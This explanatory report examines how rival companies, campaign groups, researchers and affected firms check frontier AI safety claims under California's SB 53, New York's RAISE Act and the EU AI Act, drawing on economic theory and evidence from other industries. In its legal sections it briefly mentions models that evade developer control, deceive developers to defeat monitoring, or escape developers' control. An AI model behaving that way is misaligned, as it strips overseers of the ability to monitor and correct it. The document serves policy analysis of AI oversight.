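# Rival companies and civil society as monitors of AI safety claims

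## AI safety claims and who can hold companies to them

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, publish statements about how dangerous their models are and how they control the danger. Regulators and state AI institutes check some of these statements. Competitors, campaign groups, independent researchers and companies that a model has harmed do much of the checking, though they have no official power.

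Some safety claims are precise enough for outsiders to check. In August 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, published a plan under which it would not release any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks such policies. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk is, if anything, greater in models that carry out tasks on their own. The California law that now binds companies to such plans took effect four months after the release.

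xAI's rule was a *safety claim*: a company's public statement about a model's risks, its safeguards, or its compliance with the law or with the company's own rules. The rule stood in a *safety framework*, the published plan in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Results for a particular model usually appear in its *system card*, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that the company publishes at release. An outsider can compare the promise in the framework with the evidence in the card. The company writes both.

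### California's SB 53

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major US companies promised governments that they would maintain and follow them, but they faced no penalty for breaking that promise. A legislature can make the frameworks enforceable by legally requiring each company to publish one and follow it. It can also forbid false statements, so that a company is liable if it claims to follow a plan that it ignores. California did both in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026.

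*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the corresponding safeguards, the use of outside assessors and security against model theft. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

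The company chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who summarized the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, showed how much discretion this leaves companies. It already had a detailed voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but just before SB 53 took effect it published a second, less detailed document for the purposes of the new law. On Gallagher's reading, only the second document binds the company.

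The ban on misleading statements may reach further, because its wording is not confined to the official framework. It bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that misread its own ambiguous wording has a plausible defence against a charge of misleading the public. The text provides no matching defence for a large developer that fails to follow its framework.

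"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
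- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice and a model that leaks private data. Monitors who find such faults need to rely on another law.

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Gallagher compares that figure with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and doubts that the penalty deters anyone, though several violations could add up. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law gives outsiders no *private right of action* (a rule that lets private parties sue over a breach), so a campaign group has no *standing* (the legal right to bring a case) to enforce a framework. The group can still publish its finding or send it to the attorney general.

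Members of the public can also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A company's broken promise does not qualify on its own. The Office must review reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public. All the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the Office will produce a yearly summary containing only anonymized, aggregated information.

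The penalty section has the same wording in the 2026 edition of the code, which Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* reproduces. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the duty, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The most relevant new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. On that account, neither bill restores the duty to hire an auditor.

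Private enforcement did not expand much either. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, found one new private right of action among the AI bills, for children harmed by a companion chatbot. But SB 53 leaves remedies under older laws intact, including those under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that prosecutors and some private parties can use against unlawful or fraudulent business practices.

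### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed a much-altered version on 27 March 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the versions. The final act copies the framework duty and definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. It is stricter than SB 53 on incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and on repeat violations, for which the maximum penalty rises from $1 million to $3 million.

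The amendments also removed much that would have helped outsiders. They dropped the original act's requirements for a yearly independent audit and publication of a redacted report, its ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its protections for employees who raised safety concerns. New York did gain a specialist office in its Department of Financial Services, with power to write further rules, including new publication requirements. California gave its agency no comparable power, so New York may end up with more for outsiders to read.

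That office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened registration for developers on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also starts in 2027. The future of all three depends on Congress, which the White House has urged since March 2026 to override state AI laws.

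### Complaint routes under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, who may complain depends on whether the complaint concerns a general-purpose *model* or an AI *system* built on one, such as a chatbot. Articles 53 to 55 require model makers to provide documentation, have a copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks. The last duty comes closest to what companies promise in their safety frameworks.

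Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, which must take the complaint into account. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the sole authority for most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It takes complaints about these systems through an online form, but the instructions in the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* exclude infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A campaign group can therefore use the form to complain about a chatbot, but not to complain that the developer skipped a risk evaluation of the underlying model.

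Article 89(2) of the EU AI Act lets *downstream providers*, companies that build a system on a general-purpose model, complain to the Commission that the model's maker infringed Articles 53 to 55. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, published on 31 July 2026, a complainant must identify itself, show that it qualifies and give reasons. Few may want to complain, because they may still need the accused company's model to run their own products. That company can also read the complaint file to prepare its defence, and the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

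Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. The Commission appointed the panel's members, up to 60 independent experts, on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Researchers outside the panel cannot issue an alert. But most members are academics and some come from civil society, as the European Commission notes, so they can bring outside findings to the panel. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

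A campaign group that doubts a frontier model's safety evaluation thus has no formal channel of its own to the AI Office. It can still write to the Office, which may open an investigation on its own initiative or at the request of a market surveillance authority, according to *Recital 162*. In principle, the group could also complain to a national authority under Article 85 and hope that the authority refers the matter to the Office.

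Companies can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the AI Office may monitor whether they keep to it. But the legislators wrote in July 2026 that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity (Council of the EU, 2026), so a signatory could follow the Code and still infringe the Act. Presumably a breach of the Code is also only evidence of an infringement, not an infringement itself. Outsiders have few ways to hold signatories to the safety chapter. OpenAI's web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, accepts complaints only about the copyright chapter.

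That July 2026 text, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July. It gave the AI Office new powers to demand information, run evaluations and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. The complaint routes remain in place. Article 85 is unchanged in the consolidated version that Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, the Commission published its Article 89(2) channel four days after the changes took effect, and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists no change to Article 90.

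### Four kinds of outside monitor

An *outside monitor* checks safety claims without official power. Competitors are the best equipped to do this because their staff build and test similar models every day. But they usually have only *black-box access* to a rival's model, which means they can send it inputs and see its outputs, but can't see its internals, its training or its use inside the company. They also want customers, and perhaps rules that burden a rival more than themselves, and they have little reason to publicise a fault that their own models share.

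*Campaign groups* mostly compare published documents, such as frameworks with system cards or old versions with new ones, as the Midas Project did with xAI. They want companies to change their policies or legislators to tighten the law. Because their evidence is public, others can easily verify it, but it seldom goes beyond what the company chose to disclose. *Independent researchers* produce new evidence, many of them by *red-teaming*, or deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. They want publishable results, and they need the company to keep letting them use the model.

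*Affected companies* include businesses that a model has damaged and downstream providers that received poor documentation. They hold logs, contracts and records of loss that no other outsider has, but only for their own case. They want compensation or a fix, and of the four monitors they are the most likely to have standing in court. None of the four can routinely see how a developer uses unreleased models internally. Under SB 53, developers send summaries of the risks from this use to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

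Whistleblowers, unlike outside monitors, work for or with the company and report what they learned there. They also have their own channels, such as the AI Office's anonymous reporting tool.

### Five steps from a finding to changed conduct

A monitor can be right about a broken promise and still change nothing. Cases are easier to compare by how far each one got along this chain:

1. **Detect.** Someone notices that a claim and the facts do not match.
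2. **Document.** The monitor records the mismatch well enough for a stranger to check it.
3. **Bring it to an authority or the public.** The monitor files a complaint, sues or publishes.
4. **Official action.** A regulator, prosecutor or court opens an investigation, issues an order or imposes a penalty.
5. **Changed conduct.** The company alters the model, the safeguard or its practice. Rewording the claim so that it fits the old conduct does not count.

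Some cases skip the fourth step because a company may give in to bad publicity alone. Gallagher's account of the xAI case includes the first three steps but no official action.

An *enforcement trigger* is an outside finding, complaint or lawsuit that leads an authority or court to act. Triggers are hard to identify with confidence. An authority that acts after a complaint may already have been working on the matter, so the timing is weak evidence that the complaint prompted the action unless the authority cites the complaint or relies on its evidence. An authority's silence is equally hard to interpret. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaching its own framework by releasing the GPT-5.3-Codex model, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

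## What economic theory predicts about private watchdogs

Legislators know far less about the work of government agencies than the agencies do, and regulators have the same problem with AI companies. Economists and political scientists have modelled what happens when such supervisors rely on outsiders for information. They disagree mainly about how much the outsiders' own interests spoil the result.

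### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for the US Congress to oversee agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they write rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress does well to prefer fire alarms, because other people spend most of the time and money that monitoring takes, and an agency that fears complaints may follow the rules before anyone complains. The EU's complaint form for AI systems is a fire alarm in this sense, while the AI Office can conduct police patrols by using its power to run evaluations.

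The value of an alarm depends on who raises it. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) models an election in which voters cannot see whether a politician chose the right policy, but a third party may find out. The paper compares a neutral observer, a challenger who wants the politician's job, and an activist who wants one policy regardless of the facts. A rival company resembles the challenger, and some campaign groups resemble the activist.

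If voters cannot check the evidence, only the neutral observer helps them. A challenger would allege failure whatever it had found, so voters learn nothing from the allegation. If voters can check the evidence very easily, the challenger becomes valuable because it reports all the bad news it has. It still hides the good news, but the politician will publish that, so together they reveal everything that either can prove. The activist is less useful because it also hides bad news about its favourite policy, and a politician who adopts that policy benefits from the silence.

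True alarms can also push the politician the wrong way. Suppose a politician's private judgement about which policy is better is right with probability *q*. If it is wrong, the challenger finds proof with probability π₁. If the politician goes against that judgement and the other policy turns out to be the mistake, the challenger finds proof with probability π₀. The risk of exposure is (1 − *q*)π₁ for following the judgement and *q*π₀ for going against it. When the challenger is the only source of evidence, the politician therefore picks the policy that is probably worse if

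π₁/π₀ > *q*/(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 0.7, that happens once mistakes under the better policy are more than about 2.3 times as easy to expose. An AI company could face a similar choice between releasing a model early to a limited group of users and using it internally for longer. Outsiders see almost nothing of internal use, so the company has a reason to keep the model internal even if it thinks release is probably safer.

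### A formal role for public-interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite wanted outsiders to do more than raise alarms. A regulator that deals with the same company for years can win its voluntary cooperation, but the closeness also encourages *capture*, in which the regulator starts to serve the industry. In *Tripartism*, an article that preceded their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, they point out that the usual remedies for capture (rotating staff, limiting officials' discretion and making one agency cover several industries) also damage cooperation.

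Their alternative, tripartism, makes a public-interest group the third party to regulation. In the book's version, the group sees all the information the regulator sees, sits in on negotiations with the company and has the same power to sue or prosecute. If the regulator lets a violator off, the group can bring the case instead.

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the influence of interest groups seriously enough, so their reforms are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite did foresee that a company might capture the watchdog group as well. They proposed keeping the group's seat contestable, so that a rival could displace a group that had grown too friendly with the company. This helps against a lazy or corrupt group, but less against a sincere one whose members want something different from what the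 public wants.

### Too much private enforcement, or too little

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed handing enforcement to private firms. Anyone could investigate and prosecute a violation. A successful enforcer would keep the whole fine, and an unsuccessful one would pay the defendant's legal costs. The scheme would also reduce bribery, because the enforcer could already collect as much as the offender stood to lose.

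Landes and Posner (1974) replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that this would produce too much enforcement. They built on the economic approach in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), where a potential offender responds to both the size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it. To an offender who cares only about the average outcome, a 1% chance of a $1,000 fine is as bad as a certain fine of $10. Catching offenders is expensive and collecting fines is cheap, so society saves money by setting high fines and catching few people.

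A public agency can follow that policy by leaving most violations alone. Private enforcers would not, because the fine is their income. If anyone may enter the business, enforcers expand until their total income from fines equals their total costs:

*f* × *p* × *O* = *r* × *R*

Here *f* is the fine, *p* the chance of catching and convicting an offender, *O* the number of offences, *R* the resources that enforcers use and *r* the price of those resources. When the legislature raises *f*, enforcers spend more on each offence and *p* rises, although the higher fine was meant to let *p* fall.

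Private enforcers would also pursue every violation they could profit from, including conduct that the legislature banned only because it drafted the rule too broadly. An agency can overlook such cases, as traffic police overlook minor infractions. Landes and Posner worried less about fabricated cases, arguing that framing an innocent person is usually a poor investment and that public prosecutors do it too. They also conceded that they had compared private enforcement with ideal public enforcement, not with real agencies.

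Landes and Posner's argument doesn't apply when the victim usually knows who is responsible, as with a broken contract or a car crash. In these cases *p* is close to one without costly investigation, so the fine can match the harm plus the cost of enforcement, and nobody has a reason to overspend on detection. They think this helps explain why states leave contracts and accidents to private suits but keep police for burglary and tax evasion.

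Other economists expected private enforcers to do too little. In 1980, A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that an enforcer who earns money from each detection loses income when deterrence works, and so will not monitor intensively enough to deter violations. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* builds on this argument.

For frontier AI, too little private monitoring seems likelier than too much. SB 53 gives outsiders neither a right to sue nor a share of the penalty, so the prospect of collecting fines won't lead them to overspend. Landes and Posner note that enforcers funded by fines avoid the free-rider problem, while those funded by the people they protect face it, because people can benefit from the protection without paying. Campaign groups that depend on donations have much the same problem.

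### When interested parties bring out the truth

A regulator that receives a complaint must also decide whether to believe it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who hears only from people with a stake in the outcome. These people can withhold any information they like but cannot lie, because their claims can be verified.

Under that assumption, a single biased source can be enough. *Adversary Inferences* (Easterbrook, 1996), an essay on trials by a US federal judge, explains why with the example of a car salesman who promises "at least 35 miles to the gallon". A sceptical buyer concludes that the car gets exactly 35, because the salesman would have said 36 if that were true. If the salesman does not mention the bumpers, the buyer assumes that they only just meet the legal minimum. The buyer therefore learns about the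 car's weaknesses even though the salesman mentions only its strengths.

Easterbrook lists what this reasoning requires, drawing on Milgrom and Roberts:

- The listener can verify what the speaker says, and a false statement brings a penalty.
- The listener knows which way the speaker is biased.
- The listener knows what information matters.
- The listener knows what subjects the speaker knows about.
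- The listener could make the right decision if given all the facts.

Readers of a system card know that the company wants people to use its model. They often don't know which tests it ran, so they cannot tell whether the company suppressed a result or never ran the test. They may also be unable to verify what the card says. Outsiders with black-box access can check a stated score on a public test, but not a claim that the company's internal safeguards are adequate, and a rival that disputes that claim offers only its own word.

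Competition between sources helps less than lawyers tend to assume. Milgrom and Roberts found that it does not generally protect a decision-maker who is naive or badly informed, though it can if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate it, one of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions for full disclosure is that someone must want the truth known, whatever it is. Two companies with the same dangerous fault do not meet that condition, even if they compete fiercely for customers.

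Easterbrook doubts that even opposed lawyers bring out the truth in court, since neither knows everything the other side knows and perjury is rarely prosecuted. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, the only arrangement that is efficient, minimal and resistant to collusion is to consult parties with opposed interests one after another, in public. If this result carries over to AI, an authority would learn more by publishing a complaint and the company's answer than by handling both in confidence.

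### Why rivals complain about innocent companies

Rivals know an industry better than any regulator, but they may want to stop a competitor because it is doing well. *Private v. public antitrust enforcement* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2008) models both facts in the setting of antitrust law, the law against unfair restraints on competition. In the model, a company can take an action that is either illegal or efficient. Its rival knows which, and loses business either way. The government has only a rough signal, and both that signal and the court's ruling are right more than half the time.

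Complaining to the government costs a rival nothing, so it complains whether the action is a violation or efficient, and the government learns nothing. Suing costs money, so if the court is accurate enough, rivals sue only over real violations, and private suits make society better off. If the court is less accurate, rivals also sue over efficient actions, because they prefer a gamble in court to a certain loss of market share. Private suits then help only if the government is inefficient enough at litigation. Private enforcement alone is not strictly the best arrangement in any version of the model.

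Antitrust cases show that companies can be tempted to use the law against their rivals. In a case that McAfee and colleagues call a classic, Utah Pie, a small company in Salt Lake City, sued three much larger national competitors in the frozen pie market, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 1967. *The Strategic Abuse of the Antitrust Laws* (McAfee and Vakkur, 2004) lists seven strategic uses of such suits, including extracting money from a successful rival and changing the terms of a contract. Defending a suit can cost much more than bringing one, because the defendant may have to produce millions of pages of documents. The threat of a countersuit reduces this imbalance.

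According to *Private antitrust enforcement revisited*, private suits can also limit what the authority learns, because a company that can sue for itself may be less willing to help with a public case. But Lancieri (2026), in *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, analysed all 474 Supreme Court antitrust decisions over 130 years and argues that private litigation is irreplaceable in any lasting revival of US antitrust policy.

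### Worked example: should a rival complain?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company is considering a complaint that a competitor misstated its safety tests. Preparing the complaint costs $1 million, and the company gains $20 million in business if the authority upholds it. The competitor may respond with a counter-complaint, and the company would lose $20 million if that succeeded. The net value of complaining is the expected gain, minus the preparation cost, minus the expected loss from a counter-complaint.

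| Complaint | Expected gain | Cost | Expected loss from counter-complaint | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, from a rival with a clean record | 40% × $20m = $8m | $1m | 5% × $20m = $1m | +$6m |
| True, from a rival with the same fault | 40% × $20m = $8m | $1m | 40% × $20m = $8m | −$1m |
| False, from a rival with a clean record | 15% × $20m = $3m | $1m | 5% × $20m = $1m | +$1m |

A rival with the same fault stays silent because its competitor can prove the same things about it. The gain from complaining and the loss from a counter-complaint cancel out, leaving only the cost of making the complaint. Here a true complaint is no longer worth making once the chance of a successful counter-complaint exceeds 35%.

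The false complaint is profitable because the authority wrongly upholds 15% of such complaints. If the authority cut that rate to 5%, the complainant would lose $1 million on average. McAfee and colleagues suggest a different remedy, charging rivals a fee for starting a public case. A fee of $2 million would make the false complaint unprofitable and leave the honest, clean rival $4 million ahead. The fee would also shut out most campaign groups, which gain no business from a successful complaint, so an authority would need to exempt them.

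The clean rival also gains less if it has to share the competitor's lost customers with other companies. If they spread evenly over four rivals, the complainant gets $5 million instead of $20 million. Its expected gain drops to $2 million, and the true complaint only breaks even, so each rival would prefer that another one complained.

### Worked example: does a $1 million fine deter early release?

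Suppose a company can release a model a month early and earn an extra $30 million by skipping a promised safety test. The profit figure is invented, but the maximum fine of $1 million per violation comes from SB 53. The company compares the extra profit with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught and punished.

If the fine is capped at $1 million and breaking the promise earns $30 million, the expected penalty is $100,000 at a 10% chance of detection, $500,000 at 50% and $1 million at 100%. Outside monitors who raised the chance from 10% to 100% would add only $900,000 to the expected cost of breaking the promise. To remove the profit from this one violation, the fine would have to be $30 million if detection were certain, $60 million at a 50% chance and $300 million at 10%. The standard remedy for imperfect detection is a higher fine, but the cap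 rules that out.

Exposure can also lose the company business. If it would also lose $100 million in contracts, a 50% chance of exposure costs it $50 million on average, and skipping the test is no longer profitable. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is only $10 million, and skipping the test is profitable again. In this example, outside monitors deter the company almost entirely through its customers. That works only for faults that customers care about, and they may not care much about a small risk of catastrophe that would fall mostly on other people.

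### Predictions

These models make several predictions about AI companies and the outsiders who watch them. The closest existing tests are studies of citizen suits and fraud detection in other industries.

1. Outsiders should catch faults that appear in a model's outputs or in a comparison of published documents, because strangers can verify them cheaply. They should mostly miss faults in training, in unreleased models and in internal use.
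2. A harm with an identifiable victim should lead to more cases than a risk spread over everyone. A company knows when a model has damaged its servers, but no one in particular is the victim of a skipped weapons test.
3. Rivals should speak up about faults that they do not share, that customers care about and that would send them much of the lost business. They should keep quiet about faults common to the industry, leaving those to campaign groups and researchers. Frequent complaints between companies with the same weakness would count against this prediction.
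4. Some complaints from rivals should be false or trivial, especially where complaining is free and the authority lacks the expertise to tell.
5. Companies should change their conduct when exposure costs them customers or contracts, and seldom because of a fine as small as California's.
6. Companies under close watch should make vaguer safety claims and move risky activity to places that outsiders cannot see. If claims instead become more precise as scrutiny grows, the incentive to hide is weaker than Cameron and Gordon's model implies.

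## What the record of other industries shows

Companies seldom expose their rivals' misconduct, at least in corporate fraud, the one field where researchers have counted such cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced who first exposed 216 large US frauds. Clients and competitors together exposed seven.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck and colleagues started from lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. Law firms sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so a serious fraud is unlikely to come to light without a suit following, but many of the suits are baseless. They kept only suits against US companies with more than $750 million in assets, then dropped most of those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. These and a few smaller filters cut 2,171 suits to 216. For each one, they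 read about 800 news articles to find out who had exposed the fraud. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower.

The company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Other people exposed the remaining 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
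|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
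| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, gain from bad news about a company much as a rival does, but they tend to hide their role. Dyck and colleagues could identify only five from the news, and inferred the other 17 from unusually heavy betting against the company in the three months before the exposure. They acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off whoever got the credit. A rival could have secretly done the same.

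The low figure for competitors fits the prediction that rivals mostly keep quiet, but it is weak evidence about AI. Companies cannot inspect a rival's accounts, so the competitors may have stayed silent because they knew nothing. An AI company can buy access to a rival's released model and test it, so rivals should find more faults in AI products than in company accounts, whether or not they report them.

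In the fraud cases, people without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud, though this effect disappeared when larger frauds were given more weight. People who stood to earn money from the exposure were 23 points more likely to do so. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, an employee who reports a fraud against it can claim 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds, compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries. The rewards do not seem to have attracted baseless suits, since a smaller share of suits was screened out in healthcare (13 of 30) than elsewhere (272 of 471).

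Official duties also made a difference. After the Enron scandal, Congress and the accounting profession tightened the rules for auditors, and the auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% to 24%. Congress also gave employees more protection against dismissal, but employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. Only 38 of the cases ended after the reforms, and several reforms came at once, so it is hard to separate the effects of each rule.

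These figures cover only frauds that somebody caught. They are also alleged frauds, since nearly all such suits settle without an admission or a verdict. The bigger limitation for AI is that every case began with a loss to shareholders, and skipping a weapons test may never cause one. Employees would know that the test was skipped, so they probably matter at least as much in AI as they did in accounting.

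### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor sees much more than an outsider, but usually works for the company it checks. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year. The rate was 15% when someone else outside the company exposed the fraud, and 5% for large companies in general.

A randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on their clients (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator certified auditors and could strike off dishonest ones, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years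 in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors were skipping measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
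- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. When the engineering colleges measured the same chimneys, they found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so recruiting better auditors does not explain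 all of the improvement.

About six months after the last audit, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. A few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The paper links this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories. Honest auditing might have changed little without a regulator that acted on the reports.

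The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show which of them worked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers introduced it for all the reformed factories at once, without a random comparison.

Paying auditors from a common fund would be as easy for AI as for textiles, but rewarding them for accuracy would be harder. Two teams can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the results, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat's experience also suggests that a register of approved auditors, like the one California plans for AI, does not guarantee honest audits.

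### Do private lawsuits replace public enforcement?

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 lets anyone with standing sue a polluter in federal court after giving 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency. Successful plaintiffs recover their legal costs, but any penalty goes to the Treasury. If legislators added such a right to California's SB 53, would the attorney general enforce the law less?

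Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, found that citizen suits over pollution *crowd in* public monitoring, meaning that officials check more, but significantly *crowd out* public sanctions, meaning that officials punish less. Simply comparing places with many and few lawsuits would not establish this, because plaintiffs and inspectors may both go where pollution is worst. The study therefore used instruments, which are factors (here related to the courts) that should affect how often private parties sue without directly affecting what officials do.

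Officials plausibly use lawsuits to decide where to look, then leave the punishment to the plaintiff. An earlier theoretical paper, *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007), similarly predicts that a regulator with limited powers relies more on citizen suits as the penalty it expects from them rises. With fewer official sanctions, private groups more often decide which violations matter and when to settle, though enforcement need not be weaker if their suits stop the pollution.

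Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, objects that Langpap and Shimshack counted only lawsuits that reached a court, while most disputes settle earlier. Gardner therefore obtained the EPA's database of notices that plaintiffs must send before suing. Between 2003 and 2012, groups that each sent at least 50 notices accounted for more than a third of the total, and individuals defending their local river were a small minority.

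Regular plaintiffs choose their cases strategically. Gardner found that interest groups sued less where judges were conservative and where the EPA did little enforcement, while occasional plaintiffs showed no such pattern. The Sierra Club, a large environmental group, also turned down otherwise strong cases because they were "simply too far away" from its San Francisco headquarters. The most active plaintiffs tend to sue where officials already enforce the law, probably because an official finding of a violation saves them the cost of investigating. Senator Philip Hart had supported citizen suits in 1971 because he expected the opposite, that the public would step in where officials failed to act.

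Gardner's result is a correlation. It does not contradict the earlier finding, because Langpap and Shimshack studied how officials respond to lawsuits rather than how plaintiffs respond to officials. Together, the papers suggest that private suits depend on public enforcement for evidence but partly replace it in punishing violators. If so, cutting the agency's budget in the hope that citizens will take over could reduce both public enforcement and private suits.

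Citizen suits have also remained rare. According to Gardner, courts rarely decide more than 20 Clean Water Act citizen suits a year, while the EPA reported an average of 255 civil settlements a year between 2000 and 2005. Before 1980, environmental groups sued fewer than ten polluting companies a year because they thought challenging the EPA's rules was more effective. That preference lasted. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that, across US environmental law, only 18% of citizen suits over 16 years were "retail" suits against private entities, while suits challenging major policies dominated.

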